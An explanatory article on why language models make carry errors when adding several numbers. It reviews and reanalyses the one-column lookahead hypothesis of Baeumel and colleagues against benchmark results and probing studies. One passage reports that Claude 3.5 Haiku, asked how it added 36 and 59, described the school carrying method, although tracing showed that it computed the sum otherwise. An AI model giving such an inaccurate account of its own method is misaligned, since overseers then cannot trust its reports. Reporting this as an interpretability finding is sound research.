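# Limited carry lookahead as an explanation of errors in multi-operand addition by language models

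## Why writing a sum from left to right requires predicting carries

Limited carry lookahead is a proposed explanation for the mistakes that large language models make when they add numbers. These models normally write the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. A model therefore has to choose each digit before it has worked through the columns that might carry into it. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that models predict the carry by checking only the next column to the right (the one-column lookahead rule), and that errors occur when that column isn't enough to determine the carry.

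Language models make many errors in addition. Baeumel and colleagues gave four small open models (Mistral-7B, two sizes of Gemma-2, and Llama-3-8B) sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, and accuracy fell steeply as more numbers were added. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly large commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. Every model without a code tool dropped well below full accuracy as the numbers got longer. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

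### Column addition

The school method stacks the numbers so that units stand under units and tens under tens. Call each number an operand, and let k be how many there are. In every column, beginning at the right, the method goes as follows:

- Add the operands' digits in that column. The result is the column sum, t.
- Add the incoming carry, c, which is whatever the column to the right has sent over. The units column receives nothing, so its c is 0. The total is T = t + c.
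- Write down T mod 10, which is the last digit of T.
- Send ⌊T/10⌋ to the next column on the left. The brackets mean "round down", so a total of 12 sends 1 and a total of 28 sends 2.

The standard example in what follows is 147 + 255, which Baeumel and colleagues also use:

| Column | Digits | t | c | T | Digit written | Carry sent left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
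| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 402. Someone who adds from right to left doesn't have to predict carries, because they have already written down each carry before they reach its column.

### The same sum from the left

Writing the sum from left to right starts with the hundreds. The hundreds digits add to 3, so the answer begins with 3, or with 4 if the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add to 9, so that column produces a carry only if it receives one from the units. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the units column, two places to the right, where 7 + 5 = 12 produces a carry and makes the first digit 4.

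A model that writes a sum from left to right must choose the leading digit before it has written the tens or units, and it cannot change that digit afterward. Adding one to an operand can change every digit of the sum. For example, 147 + 252 is 399, while 147 + 253 is 400.

In a sum of two numbers, a column's own digits usually determine whether it sends a carry. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always sends one. In 147 + 291, for example, the tens digits sum to 13, so a carry into the hundreds is certain whatever the units digits are. The incoming carry is never more than 1, so a column whose digits sum to 8 or less never sends a carry. A column whose digits sum to exactly 9 sends a carry only if it receives one.

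*Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (Alon, 2012) gives the chance that two random digits produce a carry in base b as (b − 1)/2b, or 45 percent in base 10. Another 45 percent of digit pairs add to 8 or less, and the remaining 10 percent add to 9.

*Carries, shuffling, and symmetric functions* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2009) gives a formula for the long-run frequency of each carry value when adding long random numbers. With two operands, the carry is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so a model that added each column but ignored carries would get about half the digits of a long sum wrong.

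### Carry chains, and sums with more operands

A carry chain occurs when a carry passes through several columns in a row. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) defines this for binary numbers: one column generates a carry from its own digits, and each of the next columns to the left passes it along because its own digits fall just short of generating one. In decimal addition of two numbers, a column passes a carry along when its digits add to 9. The sum 147 + 255 has a short chain, in which the units generate a carry (7 + 5 = 12) and the tens pass it along (4 + 5 = 9).

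Carry chains can be much longer. In 44,447 + 55,555, the units add to 12 and every other column adds to 9, so the carry passes through every column and the answer is 100,002. If the final 7 were a 2, there would be no carries and the answer would be 99,997. Changing the last digit of one operand therefore changes both the first digit of the answer and the number of digits.

Many columns in a row can carry without forming a long chain. If every column adds to 13, each sends a carry whether or not it receives one. Someone writing the sum from the left can therefore work out the carry from such a column without looking at any columns further right. The hard cases are long runs of columns that add to 9, because each of these sends a carry only if it receives one.

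With more than two operands, carries can be larger than 1, and the largest possible value is k − 1. The argument takes two lines. Suppose a column receives at most k − 1. Its digits add to at most 9k, so its total is at most 9k + k − 1, or 10k − 1, and a tenth of that, rounded down, is k − 1 again. The units column receives 0, so the limit holds from the start. (Baeumel and colleagues compute the maximum as ⌊9k/10⌋, which agrees with k − 1 up to ten operands but comes out one too low at eleven: eleven numbers that all end in 99 send a carry of 10 into the hundreds.)

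Larger carries give someone writing a sum from left to right more possible values to predict. Diaconis and Fulman show that with three long random operands the carry is 0 in a sixth of the columns, 1 in two thirds and 2 in the remaining sixth. Larger carries also make more columns depend on their neighbours. In 164 + 275 + 158, the tens add to 18. The units add to 17 and carry 1, which brings the tens to 19, and the answer is 597. In 168 + 275 + 159, the tens again add to 18, but the units add to 22 and carry 2. This brings the tens to 20, and the answer is 602. The hundreds digit therefore depends on whether the units carry 1 or 2. With two operands, a column sum of 18 would always carry 1, because the incoming carry could not exceed 1.

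### What the model has in front of it

The prompt, which is the text the model receives before it writes anything, contains all the operands, so the model isn't missing any information. Language models are usually transformers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers as combining attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with layers that process information at each position. When the model writes the leading digit, attention can draw on every digit of every operand, including the units.

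Carries can be found without working through the columns one at a time from the right. Engineers have long built "carry-lookahead" circuits, which work out for many columns at once which of them generate a carry and which would pass one along, and then combine the results. Bie and colleagues point out that basic arithmetic is generally among the tasks that modern architectures, including transformers, can in principle perform exactly. It remains to explain which computation a trained model actually performs on the digits before it writes, and how far to the right that computation reaches.

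A language model can add without using the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They found that one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel one uses a memorized table of digit pairs to establish that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, so a model's own description of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

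Language models write one token at a time, a token being a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, and the number of digits a token can hold varies between models. Mistral and Gemma-2 give each digit its own token, so they write 402 in three steps. Llama-3 typically writes 402 as a single token, producing all three digits together, so it faces the left-to-right problem only when the answer needs more than one token. For 231,234 + 124,514, it has to write 355 before 748, even though a carry from the right-hand group can change the left-hand one.

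Multi-digit tokens add a further difficulty because their boundaries may not match where a person would put the commas. Bie and colleagues explain that GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and puts any leftover digits at the end, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 rather than 1, 234 and 567.

### Probes and interventions

Counting wrong answers shows where a model fails, but different computations could produce the same failures. To distinguish between these computations, researchers also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output.

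A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one particular quantity from a model's activations. Baeumel and colleagues recorded activations just as a model was about to write the hundreds digit of a sum. They then trained separate probes to read the hundreds, tens and units digits of the answer, using 4,500 sums for training and 500 for testing. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might learn to do the addition itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about what the model computes.

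A successful probe shows that information is available in a model's activations, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that availability is different from causal use. For example, in *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) could read both the wrong digit that a model was about to write and the correct one from a single set of activations. A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list many cases of such encoding in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks.

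Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a representation by replacing part of its activations during a run and observing how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed the activity representing Texas and switched on the activity representing California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The equivalent test for addition is to replace the activity that seems to represent a carry and check whether the next digit changes by one.

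### Direct answers, and the competing explanations

A model needs to predict carries only when it answers directly. Baeumel and colleagues ensured this by ending the prompt at the equals sign. Bie and colleagues used the instruction "Write just the answer", which is somewhat weaker because it limits only what a model prints, and a reasoning model may still generate intermediate text first.

The task is different when a model can run code. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a code tool, it usually computed the sum with a short Python script, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result. Written-out working also changes the task, because the model can start with the units and have each carry available when it is needed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from runs with written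 reasoning into runs with direct answers. On average, only 17 percent of the copied states recovered the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even when models answer directly, their errors may have causes other than a short lookahead. Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and errs when noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. Tokenization may cause some errors, since Bie and colleagues found that models often add misaligned digits, shifted by the length of a token. Models may also lack capacity or practice. Where they do worse with many operands than the one-column rule predicts, Baeumel and colleagues themselves suspect too little training on such sums.

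## The one-column lookahead rule and what it predicts

Baeumel and colleagues turn the one-column lookahead rule, which they call H1, into a formula. For each digit of an answer, the formula gives the value that a model following the rule would write, or two values it would be equally likely to write. The rule therefore predicts the results of individual sums as well as average accuracy, and experiments can show it to be wrong.

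### How a model following the rule chooses a digit

Suppose a model is about to write the hundreds digit of a sum. If it follows the rule, it does the following:

- It adds the operands' digits in the hundreds column.
- It adds the digits in the next column to the right, the tens. Call this column sum t.
- It works out the smallest and largest carry that the tens could send. The smallest is ⌊t/10⌋, which is the carry if the tens receive nothing from the units. The largest is ⌊(t + cmax)/10⌋, where cmax is the largest carry that a column can receive.
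- If the two values are the same, it uses that value as the carry. If they differ, it picks one of them at random, each with a 50 percent chance.
- It adds the carry to the hundreds column sum and writes the last digit of the total.

The largest possible carry is k − 1, so cmax is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. When the smallest and largest values differ, the carry is undecided, and the model would have to use digits further right to determine it.

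The rule combines two independent assumptions. The first is that the lookahead depth L, the number of columns to the right that the model uses, is 1. The second is that the guess rule, which the model follows when the carry is undecided, is a coin toss. Baeumel and colleagues assume both, but a model could look one column ahead and guess differently, for example by always assuming the larger carry.

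With up to eleven operands, the smallest and largest possible carries differ by at most one, and the true carry is always one of them. A wrong guess therefore makes the digit wrong by exactly one (counting 9 and 0 as neighbours).

Read literally, the formula goes wrong for the units column. This column never receives a carry, so its digits always determine the carry into the tens. In 234 + 125, however, the units add to 9, and the formula would have the model choose between two tens digits with equal probability. The sensible reading sets cmax to 0 for the units column. The problem doesn't affect the published predictions, which concern the leading digit in sums of three-digit numbers.

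### Three worked sums

Baeumel and colleagues illustrate the rule with three sums. In 147 + 293, the hundreds digits add to 3 and the tens digits add to 13. The tens column sends a carry of ⌊13/10⌋ = 1 without an incoming carry and ⌊14/10⌋ = 1 with one. The carry is 1 either way, so the model doesn't have to guess. It correctly writes 3 + 1 = 4 as the hundreds digit of 440.

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits again add to 3, but the tens digits add to 9. The carry out of the tens column is ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 if the units column produces no carry and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1 if it does. The model therefore picks 3 or 4 with equal probability, which gives it a 50 percent chance of getting the first digit of the answer, 402, right. The formula doesn't use the digits the model has already written, so a wrong first digit shouldn't affect the other two. On a strict reading, the only wrong answer the model can give is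 302.

The third sum, 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, has four operands. The hundreds add to 6 and the tens add to 8 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 28. With four operands, the carry into the tens could be as large as 3, so the carry into the hundreds is either ⌊28/10⌋ = 2 or ⌊31/10⌋ = 3. The model therefore writes 8 or 9 as the hundreds digit. The units add to 21, and their carry of 2 brings the tens to 30 and makes the answer 901. If the units had added to 19 or less, the tens would have stayed below 30, and 8 would have been correct.

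A column sum of 28 leaves the carry undecided because it is only two short of 30. With four operands, the same is true of any column sum that is one to three short of a multiple of ten: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. With k operands, the carry is undecided when the last digit of the column sum t is 11 − k or more, which means only 9 for two operands and any digit except 0 for ten.

### The published predictions

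Baeumel and colleagues predict how often a model would get the leading digit right by considering the 19 possible sums of two digits in the next column, from 0 to 18. For 18 of these sums, the next column determines the carry. When the sum is 9, the model guesses and is right half the time. They calculate the predicted accuracy as (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/19, or 97.4 percent.

For four operands there are 37 possible column sums, from 0 to 36. Nine of them leave the carry undecided, so the predicted accuracy is (28 × 1 + 9 × 0.5)/37, or 87.8 percent. For ten operands it falls to 55.5 percent, because only sums that are multiples of ten determine the carry.

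For k operands, with k up to ten, (k − 1)² of the 9k + 1 possible column sums are undecided. The method therefore gives an accuracy of 1 − (k − 1)²/(2(9k + 1)).

The published figure for eleven operands, 54.0 percent, contains an arithmetic error, since the fraction printed beside it, (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.5)/100, equals 55.0 percent. The calculation also uses a maximum carry of 9, but with eleven operands the carry can reach 10. When the incoming carry can be anything from 0 to 10, a column's digits never determine its outgoing carry, so a random guess between the two possible carries would be right 50 percent of the time.

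### Correcting for how often each column sum occurs

More generally, the method treats all column sums as equally likely, which is wrong for random digits. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, only one adds to 0, but ten add to 9. The undecided case, a sum of 9, therefore comes up for 10 percent of pairs, not the 5.3 percent (one in 19) that the method implies.

With two operands, a model that looks one column ahead and tosses a coin would thus get 95.0 percent of leading digits right instead of 97.4 percent. This nearly doubles the predicted error rate, from 2.6 to 5.0 percent.

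The same correction is possible for any number of operands. The following calculation is new, not a result from Baeumel and colleagues. It assumes that the operands' digits are independent and that each is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9.

- The last digit of the column sum t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. To see why, add all the digits in the column except one. Whatever the last digit of that subtotal, adding one more random digit is equally likely to turn it into any of the ten possible last digits.
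- The carry is undecided for k − 1 of those ten last digits, namely those from 11 − k to 9.
- The carry is therefore undecided with probability (k − 1)/10.
- A coin toss is wrong in half of those cases, so the accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20.

A direct count for four operands agrees with this. Of the 10,000 ways to choose four digits, 120 add to 7, 660 add to 17 and 220 add to 27, so exactly 1,000 give a column sum ending in 7. Sums ending in 8 and in 9 also occur 1,000 times each. The carry is therefore undecided 30 percent of the time, which gives an accuracy of 85.0 percent.

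The count also explains why the published predictions are too high. The method behind them gives a column sum of 36 the same weight as a column sum of 18. Of the 10,000 possible sequences of four digits, only one adds to 36, which settles the carry, while 670 add to 18, which leaves it undecided.

A different calculation, based on an older result, confirms the formula for three operands. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) presents John Holte's formula for how the carry a column sends depends on the carry it receives. When three random numbers are added, a column that receives 0 sends 0 in 22 percent of cases, 1 in 66 percent and 2 in 12 percent, for an average of 0.9. A column that receives 2 sends 1.1 on average. Receiving 2 instead of 0 can raise the carry sent by at most one, so the difference of 0.2 between the averages means that it changes the carry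 sent in 20 percent of columns, which matches (k − 1)/10 for k = 3.

The table below compares the two sets of predictions for the leading digit, in percent. The last column gives the accuracy for a model that looks two columns ahead.

| Operands | Undecided column sums, as published | Accuracy according to Baeumel and colleagues | Accuracy with random digits, L = 1 | Accuracy with random digits, L = 2 |
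|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 19 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 4 of 28 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 9 of 37 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 98.5 |
| 5 | 16 of 46 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| 6 | 25 of 55 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 97.5 |
| 7 | 36 of 64 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 97.0 |
| 8 | 49 of 73 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| 9 | 64 of 82 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 96.0 |
| 10 | 81 of 91 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 95.5 |
| 11 | 90 of 100 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |

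With random digits, the predicted accuracy at L = 1 falls by five points for each extra operand. The published figures are all higher, by just under three points at three and four operands and by half a point at ten. The correction therefore doesn't change the main prediction that a model with only one column of lookahead should do steadily worse as the number of operands grows.

Baeumel and colleagues used operands from 100 to 899, so the digits in their experiments were not perfectly uniform. The tens and units digits range from 0 to 9, but the hundreds digits range only from 1 to 8. This matters when a sum exceeds 999, because the operands have no thousands digits and the leading digit of the sum is therefore the carry from the hundreds column.

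The effect is small, though. If the hundreds digits are random between 1 and 8, a column of three digits leaves the carry undecided 19.1 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, and a column of four digits 30.2 percent instead of 30 percent. The two-operand problems included only sums below 1,000. If the operands were otherwise random, this restriction raises the share of sums whose tens digits add to 9 from 10 percent to about 10.1 percent.

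### Looking further ahead

The same reasoning applies to deeper lookahead. A model with L = 2 can treat the next two columns as a single two-digit column. In 1,447 + 2,555, for example, it would estimate the carry into the thousands column by adding 44 and 55. The sum is 99, so the carry depends on the units digits, which the model would also need to reach the correct answer of 4,002.

Diaconis and Fulman point out that the amount carried out of a group of columns like this is the same whether one adds the columns one at a time or all together.

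With L columns in the group, the group's sum has 10^L possible endings, from all zeros to all nines, which are equally likely if the digits are random. The largest carry that can come in from the right is still k − 1, so the carry out of the group is undecided only for the k − 1 highest endings. For up to ten operands, the probability of an undecided carry is therefore (k − 1)/10^L, and tossing a coin in those cases gives an accuracy of 1 − (k − 1)/(2 × 10^L).

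Each additional column of lookahead makes undecided carries ten times rarer. At L = 2, the carry is undecided in 1 percent of sums of two operands and 9 percent of sums of ten. A model with L = 2 would get 95.5 percent of leading digits right with ten operands, slightly more than a model with L = 1 would get right with two. If the rule is right, sums of many operands are so hard because the lookahead is shallow.

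Tests on short numbers can't determine exactly how many columns ahead a model looks. When a model writes the hundreds digit in a sum of three-digit numbers, there are only two columns to the right. A model with L = 2 uses both, so it has all the information it needs to determine the carry, as does a model that uses every column. Distinguishing L = 2 from L = 3 requires at least one more column.

A model much smaller than the ones Baeumel and colleagues tested looks ahead two columns. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer only to add two numbers and then worked out its method. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the model combines three pieces of information: the sum of the digits in that column, whether the next column produces a carry or adds to 9, and whether the column after that produces a carry.

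The model could add 45 and 55, where the carry from the units passes through one column, but it was unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two. As Quirke and Barez describe the method, it registers only whether the furthest column's own digits produce a carry. If that column adds to 9, the model in effect treats it as producing no carry, rather than choosing at random. This small, specially trained model shows that training can produce a method with a fixed, limited lookahead, but it isn't evidence about the depth of lookahead in general-purpose language models.

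### What the rule rules out

Average accuracy is a fairly weak test of the rule. If a model got 5 percent of leading digits wrong in sums of two operands, but made its mistakes at random, its accuracy would match the corrected prediction exactly even though it didn't follow the rule. The rule also predicts where errors should and shouldn't occur, and these predictions are easier to distinguish from those of other explanations.

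First, a model should make no errors where the next column settles the carry. With two operands, it should get the leading digit wrong only when the next column adds to 9. If it began its answer to 147 + 293 with a 3, the rule couldn't explain the mistake.

This includes sums where a column's total is close to 10. In 142 + 261, the tens add to exactly 10 and receive no carry from the units. In 147 + 245, the tens add to 8, and a carry from the units brings them to 9. A model that estimated the carry roughly might get either sum wrong, but a model following the rule should get both right, because 10 always produces a carry and 8 never does. Bie and colleagues define "close carry errors" by a column's total after the incoming carry, so their counts include mistakes on sums like these and mix errors that the rule predicts with errors that it rules out.

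In the first version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues state this prediction strictly, saying that the rule fails "if and only if" the next column doesn't settle the carry. They also treat the rule's accuracy as an upper bound, which allows for errors with other causes, and they describe it this way in the abstract of the final version. An upper bound is harder to refute because any accuracy below the predicted value is consistent with it.

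A model that looks one column ahead can exceed the coin-toss accuracy by picking the likelier carry, so that accuracy is not an upper bound for all such models. With four operands, for instance, a column sum of 27 produces a carry of 3 only if the column receives the maximum carry of 3, which rarely happens, so 2 is the better guess.

Second, a model following the rule can't use any column beyond the next one, so changing the units digits should not affect its choice of hundreds digit. For example, 147 + 252 is 399 and 147 + 255 is 402. The operands have the same hundreds and tens digits in both problems, so the model should be equally likely to begin its answer with a 4. By contrast, the continuous carry estimate that Wen and colleagues propose uses every column to the right.

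This leads to a test that doesn't depend on the guess rule. Suppose a model adds pairs of three-digit numbers whose tens digits sum to 9, and carries into the hundreds in 70 percent of them. Its lookahead doesn't reach the units, so that rate is the same whether or not the units produce a carry. The model is right in 70 percent of the sums where they do and 30 percent of the sums where they don't.

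The two accuracies must add up to 100 percent, however often the model assumes a carry. Deciding by coin toss gives 50 and 50, and always assuming a carry gives 100 and 0. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of sums have similar hundreds and tens digits. If they do, and a model scores well above 50 percent on both, it must be using some information from the units column, and L = 1 can't be the whole explanation.

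## Tests on sums of two three-digit numbers

Baeumel and colleagues tested the one-column lookahead rule on two-operand sums by measuring how often models get the leading digit right on a large general set. They also built five small sets that separate sums in which the tens digits alone determine the carry into the hundreds from sums in which they don't. The small sets are the better test because they show where the mistakes occur.

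The models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which all write one digit per token. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

### The general test

Each prompt contained only a sum, such as "147 + 255 = ". In a second run, one solved sum came first, as in "359 + 276 = 635; 147 + 255 = ". The set contained 5,000 different problems.

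Baeumel and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0.1. At that setting a model nearly always writes the most probable token, so it would usually give the same answer if asked the same sum again. "Tossing a coin" under the rule therefore means carrying in about half of the undecided sums, not answering the same sum differently from run to run.

The models got the following percentages of leading digits right:

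| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8 | 99.2 |

Gemma-2-9B is above the supposed upper bound of 97.4 percent in both runs.

The excess could be luck if there were few problems, and there may have been fewer than 5,000. All six percentages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 problems. With 5,000 problems, the possible scores are only 0.02 apart, so it would be very unlikely for all six to be multiples of 0.2. If there were 500 problems, Gemma-2-9B made 6 mistakes without an example, compared with the 13 the formula predicts. So few mistakes would occur by chance about one time in 40.

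A firmer test uses a higher ceiling on accuracy, one that holds for any rule for guessing the carry. The following count is new and does not come from Baeumel and colleagues. There are 320,400 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers that add to less than 1,000. In 32,400 of them the tens digits add to 9, and in 12,600 of those the units digits produce a carry. For every combination of hundreds and tens digits, more sums have no carry from the units than have one. A model that can't use the units digits therefore does best by never carrying when the tens digits add to 9. It would still get those 12,600 sums wrong, which is 3.9 percent of the total, so its accuracy could be at most 96.1 percent.

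So no model with a lookahead of one column should average more than about 96.1 percent on sums like these, however it guesses. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8 percent. Even with only 500 problems, a model that averaged 96.1 percent would score that high less than one time in 1,000.

In a similar case, the first version of the paper used an older model, Gemma-7B, instead of the two Gemma-2 models, and reported that it scored 97.1 percent without an example. Mistral scored 94.6 percent in that version, slightly more than in the final one.

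Mistral and Gemma-2-2B stay below the ceiling when they see no example, which is compatible with the rule.

### Five kinds of sum

For the second test, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, which they call DS1 to DS5. The sets differ in what the tens digits add to and in whether the units send a carry:

- **DS1:** No column produces a carry, and the tens don't add to 9. Example: 231 + 124 = 355.
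- **DS2:** The units send a carry, but it stops at the tens, which add to 8 or less. Example: 236 + 125 = 361.
- **DS3:** The tens add to 9 and the units send a carry, which passes through to the hundreds. Example: 246 + 155 = 401.
- **DS4:** The tens add to 10 or more, so they send a carry by themselves. Example: 252 + 163 = 415.
- **DS5:** The tens add to 9 and the units send nothing. Example: 256 + 142 = 398.

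A model that looks one column ahead has enough information to determine the leading digit in DS1, DS2 and DS4. In DS3 and DS5, the tens digits add up to 9, so it has to guess whether the units digits produce a carry. The table gives the share of leading digits that each model got right without an example in the prompt. The last row comes from the first version.

| Model | DS1 | DS2 | DS3 | DS4 | DS5 |
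|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The three models in the final version made a total of 143 leading-digit mistakes, 135 of them in DS3 and DS5, where the rule predicts mistakes. Mistral made all 52 of its mistakes there.

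DS2 and DS4 also contain some sums that are close to the borderline. If their tens digits are otherwise random, about 20 of the DS2 sums have tens digits that add to 8, which the carry from the units raises to 9, and about 20 of the DS4 sums have tens digits that add to 10. Mistral got all of these right. If it had failed on them as often as it did in DS3 and DS5, it would have made about ten mistakes. At least for Mistral, the errors seem to come specifically from digits that add to 9, rather than from column totals near 10 in general.

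The accuracies in DS3 and DS5 are too high for a coin toss, though. A coin toss would give about 0.50 in each set, with chance variation of about 0.05 either way, and the lowest figure in the table is 0.68.

Errors on the small sets also don't fully explain those on the general test. Sums of the DS3 kind should make up 3.9 percent of the general test and sums of the DS5 kind 6.2 percent. At Mistral's error rates on the two sets, these sums would account for mistakes in about 2.7 percent of all problems, but Mistral got 6.0 percent wrong.

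Some of the extra mistakes probably have nothing to do with carries. The first version reports accuracy for each digit. The units digit never receives a carry, but Mistral got it wrong in 4.6 percent of answers when the prompt had no example. With one solved sum in the prompt, that figure fell to 1.3 percent, and leading-digit errors fell from 5.4 to 2.5 percent. The example may have helped partly by showing the model what kind of text should follow the equals sign. The small sets may also be easier than the general one, since all five printed examples add a number in the 100s to a number in the 200s.

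### Whether the models use the units digits

The test that works under any guess rule uses the sums in DS3 and DS5. If a model can't use the units digits, its accuracies on the two sets should add up to 1, or to less if it also makes other kinds of mistake. Baeumel and colleagues did not run this test.

| Model | DS3 | DS5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
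| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.67 |

With 100 sums in each set, the standard error of the total (the typical size of its chance variation) is at most 0.07. Even the smallest total, 1.43, is six standard errors above 1, so chance can't explain the gap.

The test also requires DS3 and DS5 to have similar hundreds and tens digits, but they may differ by construction. When the hundreds digits and the tens digits both add to 9, a carry from the units brings the answer to at least 1,000. The general set has no four-digit answers, and if the small sets follow the same limit, these sums can appear in DS5 but not in DS3. They would make up about 22 percent of DS5. A model could get all of them right without using the units digits, by never carrying into the hundreds when the hundreds digits add to 9.

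Given the DS3 accuracies, that could raise the totals only to 1.17 for Mistral, 1.15 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.21 for Gemma-2-9B, and the actual totals are far higher. A cleaner experiment would use matched pairs such as 246 + 155 and 246 + 152, which differ only in a units digit, and count how often the leading digit changes.

Unless the sets differ in some much larger way, the models must be using some information from the units column. They don't use it reliably. Mistral's results match those expected of a model that accounted correctly for the units in 48 percent of these sums and guessed in the rest. The figure is 43 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 74 percent for Gemma-2-9B. These percentages only express the size of the effect, since a model that always used the units but estimated the carry imprecisely, as Wen and colleagues propose, could produce the same results.

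Baeumel and colleagues noticed that Gemma-2-9B did better on DS3 than they expected, and suggest that it tends to carry in uncertain cases. Its errors provide some evidence for this. It missed 6 carries in DS3 and got 20 leading digits wrong in DS5, where the likely mistake is an unneeded carry. If both mistakes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. Mistral made 23 errors in DS3 and 29 in DS5, which shows no clear tendency either way.

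But a tendency to carry can't reconcile the one-column rule with the results. If Gemma-2-9B used only the 9 and carried 94 percent of the time, it would get only about 6 percent of the DS5 sums right, but it got 80 percent right. The rule therefore identifies the sums that are hard for these models, but a strict one-column lookahead doesn't describe how the models add them.

### What happens after a wrong first digit

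A wrong first digit often leads to more wrong digits. Baeumel and colleagues give two examples. For 246 + 155, which is 401, a model that begins with 3 tends to write 391 rather than 301. For 256 + 142, which is 398, a model that begins with 4 tends to write 400. They attribute this to the model compensating for the wrong first digit by choosing later digits that keep the answer close to the true sum.

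This explanation works well for 400, which is the closest number to 398 that begins with 4. It works less well for 391, because 399 would be closer to 401. Leaving out the carry from the units would also produce 391, since the units give 1, the tens stay at 9, and the hundreds stay at 3. But adding an unneeded carry from the units to 398 would give 408, not 400, so the two errors may have different causes.

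Both are hard to reconcile with the formula behind the one-column rule. The formula ignores the digits already written and allows only 301 as a wrong answer to 246 + 155. But a language model receives its own output as input for the next step, so a 3 in the first position can affect the next digit.

Follow-on errors come after the leading digit, so they don't distort the leading-digit results. They can inflate a count of wrong digits across the whole answer, because one missed carry can produce two or three mistakes. Bie and colleagues avoid this by classifying carry errors by the first wrong digit only. Wen and colleagues stop the model at its first mistake.

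When the leading digit is right, the rest of the answer usually is too. For Mistral and Gemma-2-9B, whole-answer accuracy in DS3 and DS5 equals leading-digit accuracy. This agrees with the rule, because the carry into the tens depends only on the units, one column away. In DS4, however, Gemma-2-2B got 99 leading digits right but only 92 whole answers, and a short lookahead can't explain the seven answers that began correctly but had a later digit wrong.

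### Other and newer models

A much larger test of a closely related model supports both conclusions. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google trained further to follow instructions, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave it 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers, each after two solved examples. This covered nearly all of the 320,400 such sums with a total below 1,000.

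The model got 3,329 answers wrong, or just over 1 percent. The hundreds digit was wrong in nearly all of these, the tens digit in 66 percent and the units digit in 16 percent. Almost all errors therefore begin at the leading digit, as the rule predicts for three-digit sums. The strict formula predicts no wrong tens digits, but follow-on errors like 391 could explain why there are so many.

The model made fewer errors than a lookahead of one column would allow. By the count given earlier, a model without access to the units digits would get about 12,600 of these sums wrong even with the best possible guessing rule. The tested model got about a quarter as many wrong. This comparison doesn't depend on matching DS3 with DS5, because Sun and colleagues tested almost every combination of digits.

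The Gemma-2-2B that Baeumel and colleagues tested did considerably worse, getting 5.4 percent of leading digits wrong when given one example. The extra training or the second example may explain the difference. Either way, a model's size and basic design do not determine how well it handles these sums.

The evidence for newer models is less direct because the studies use longer numbers and sort the errors differently. Bie and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. For each wrong answer, they found the first wrong digit and recorded how far off it was and the sum of the next column to the right. Two combinations were much more common than any other: a digit too high by one beside a column that summed to 9, and a digit too low by one beside a column that summed to 10. Across all the models, 9,890 wrong answers fit one of these patterns.

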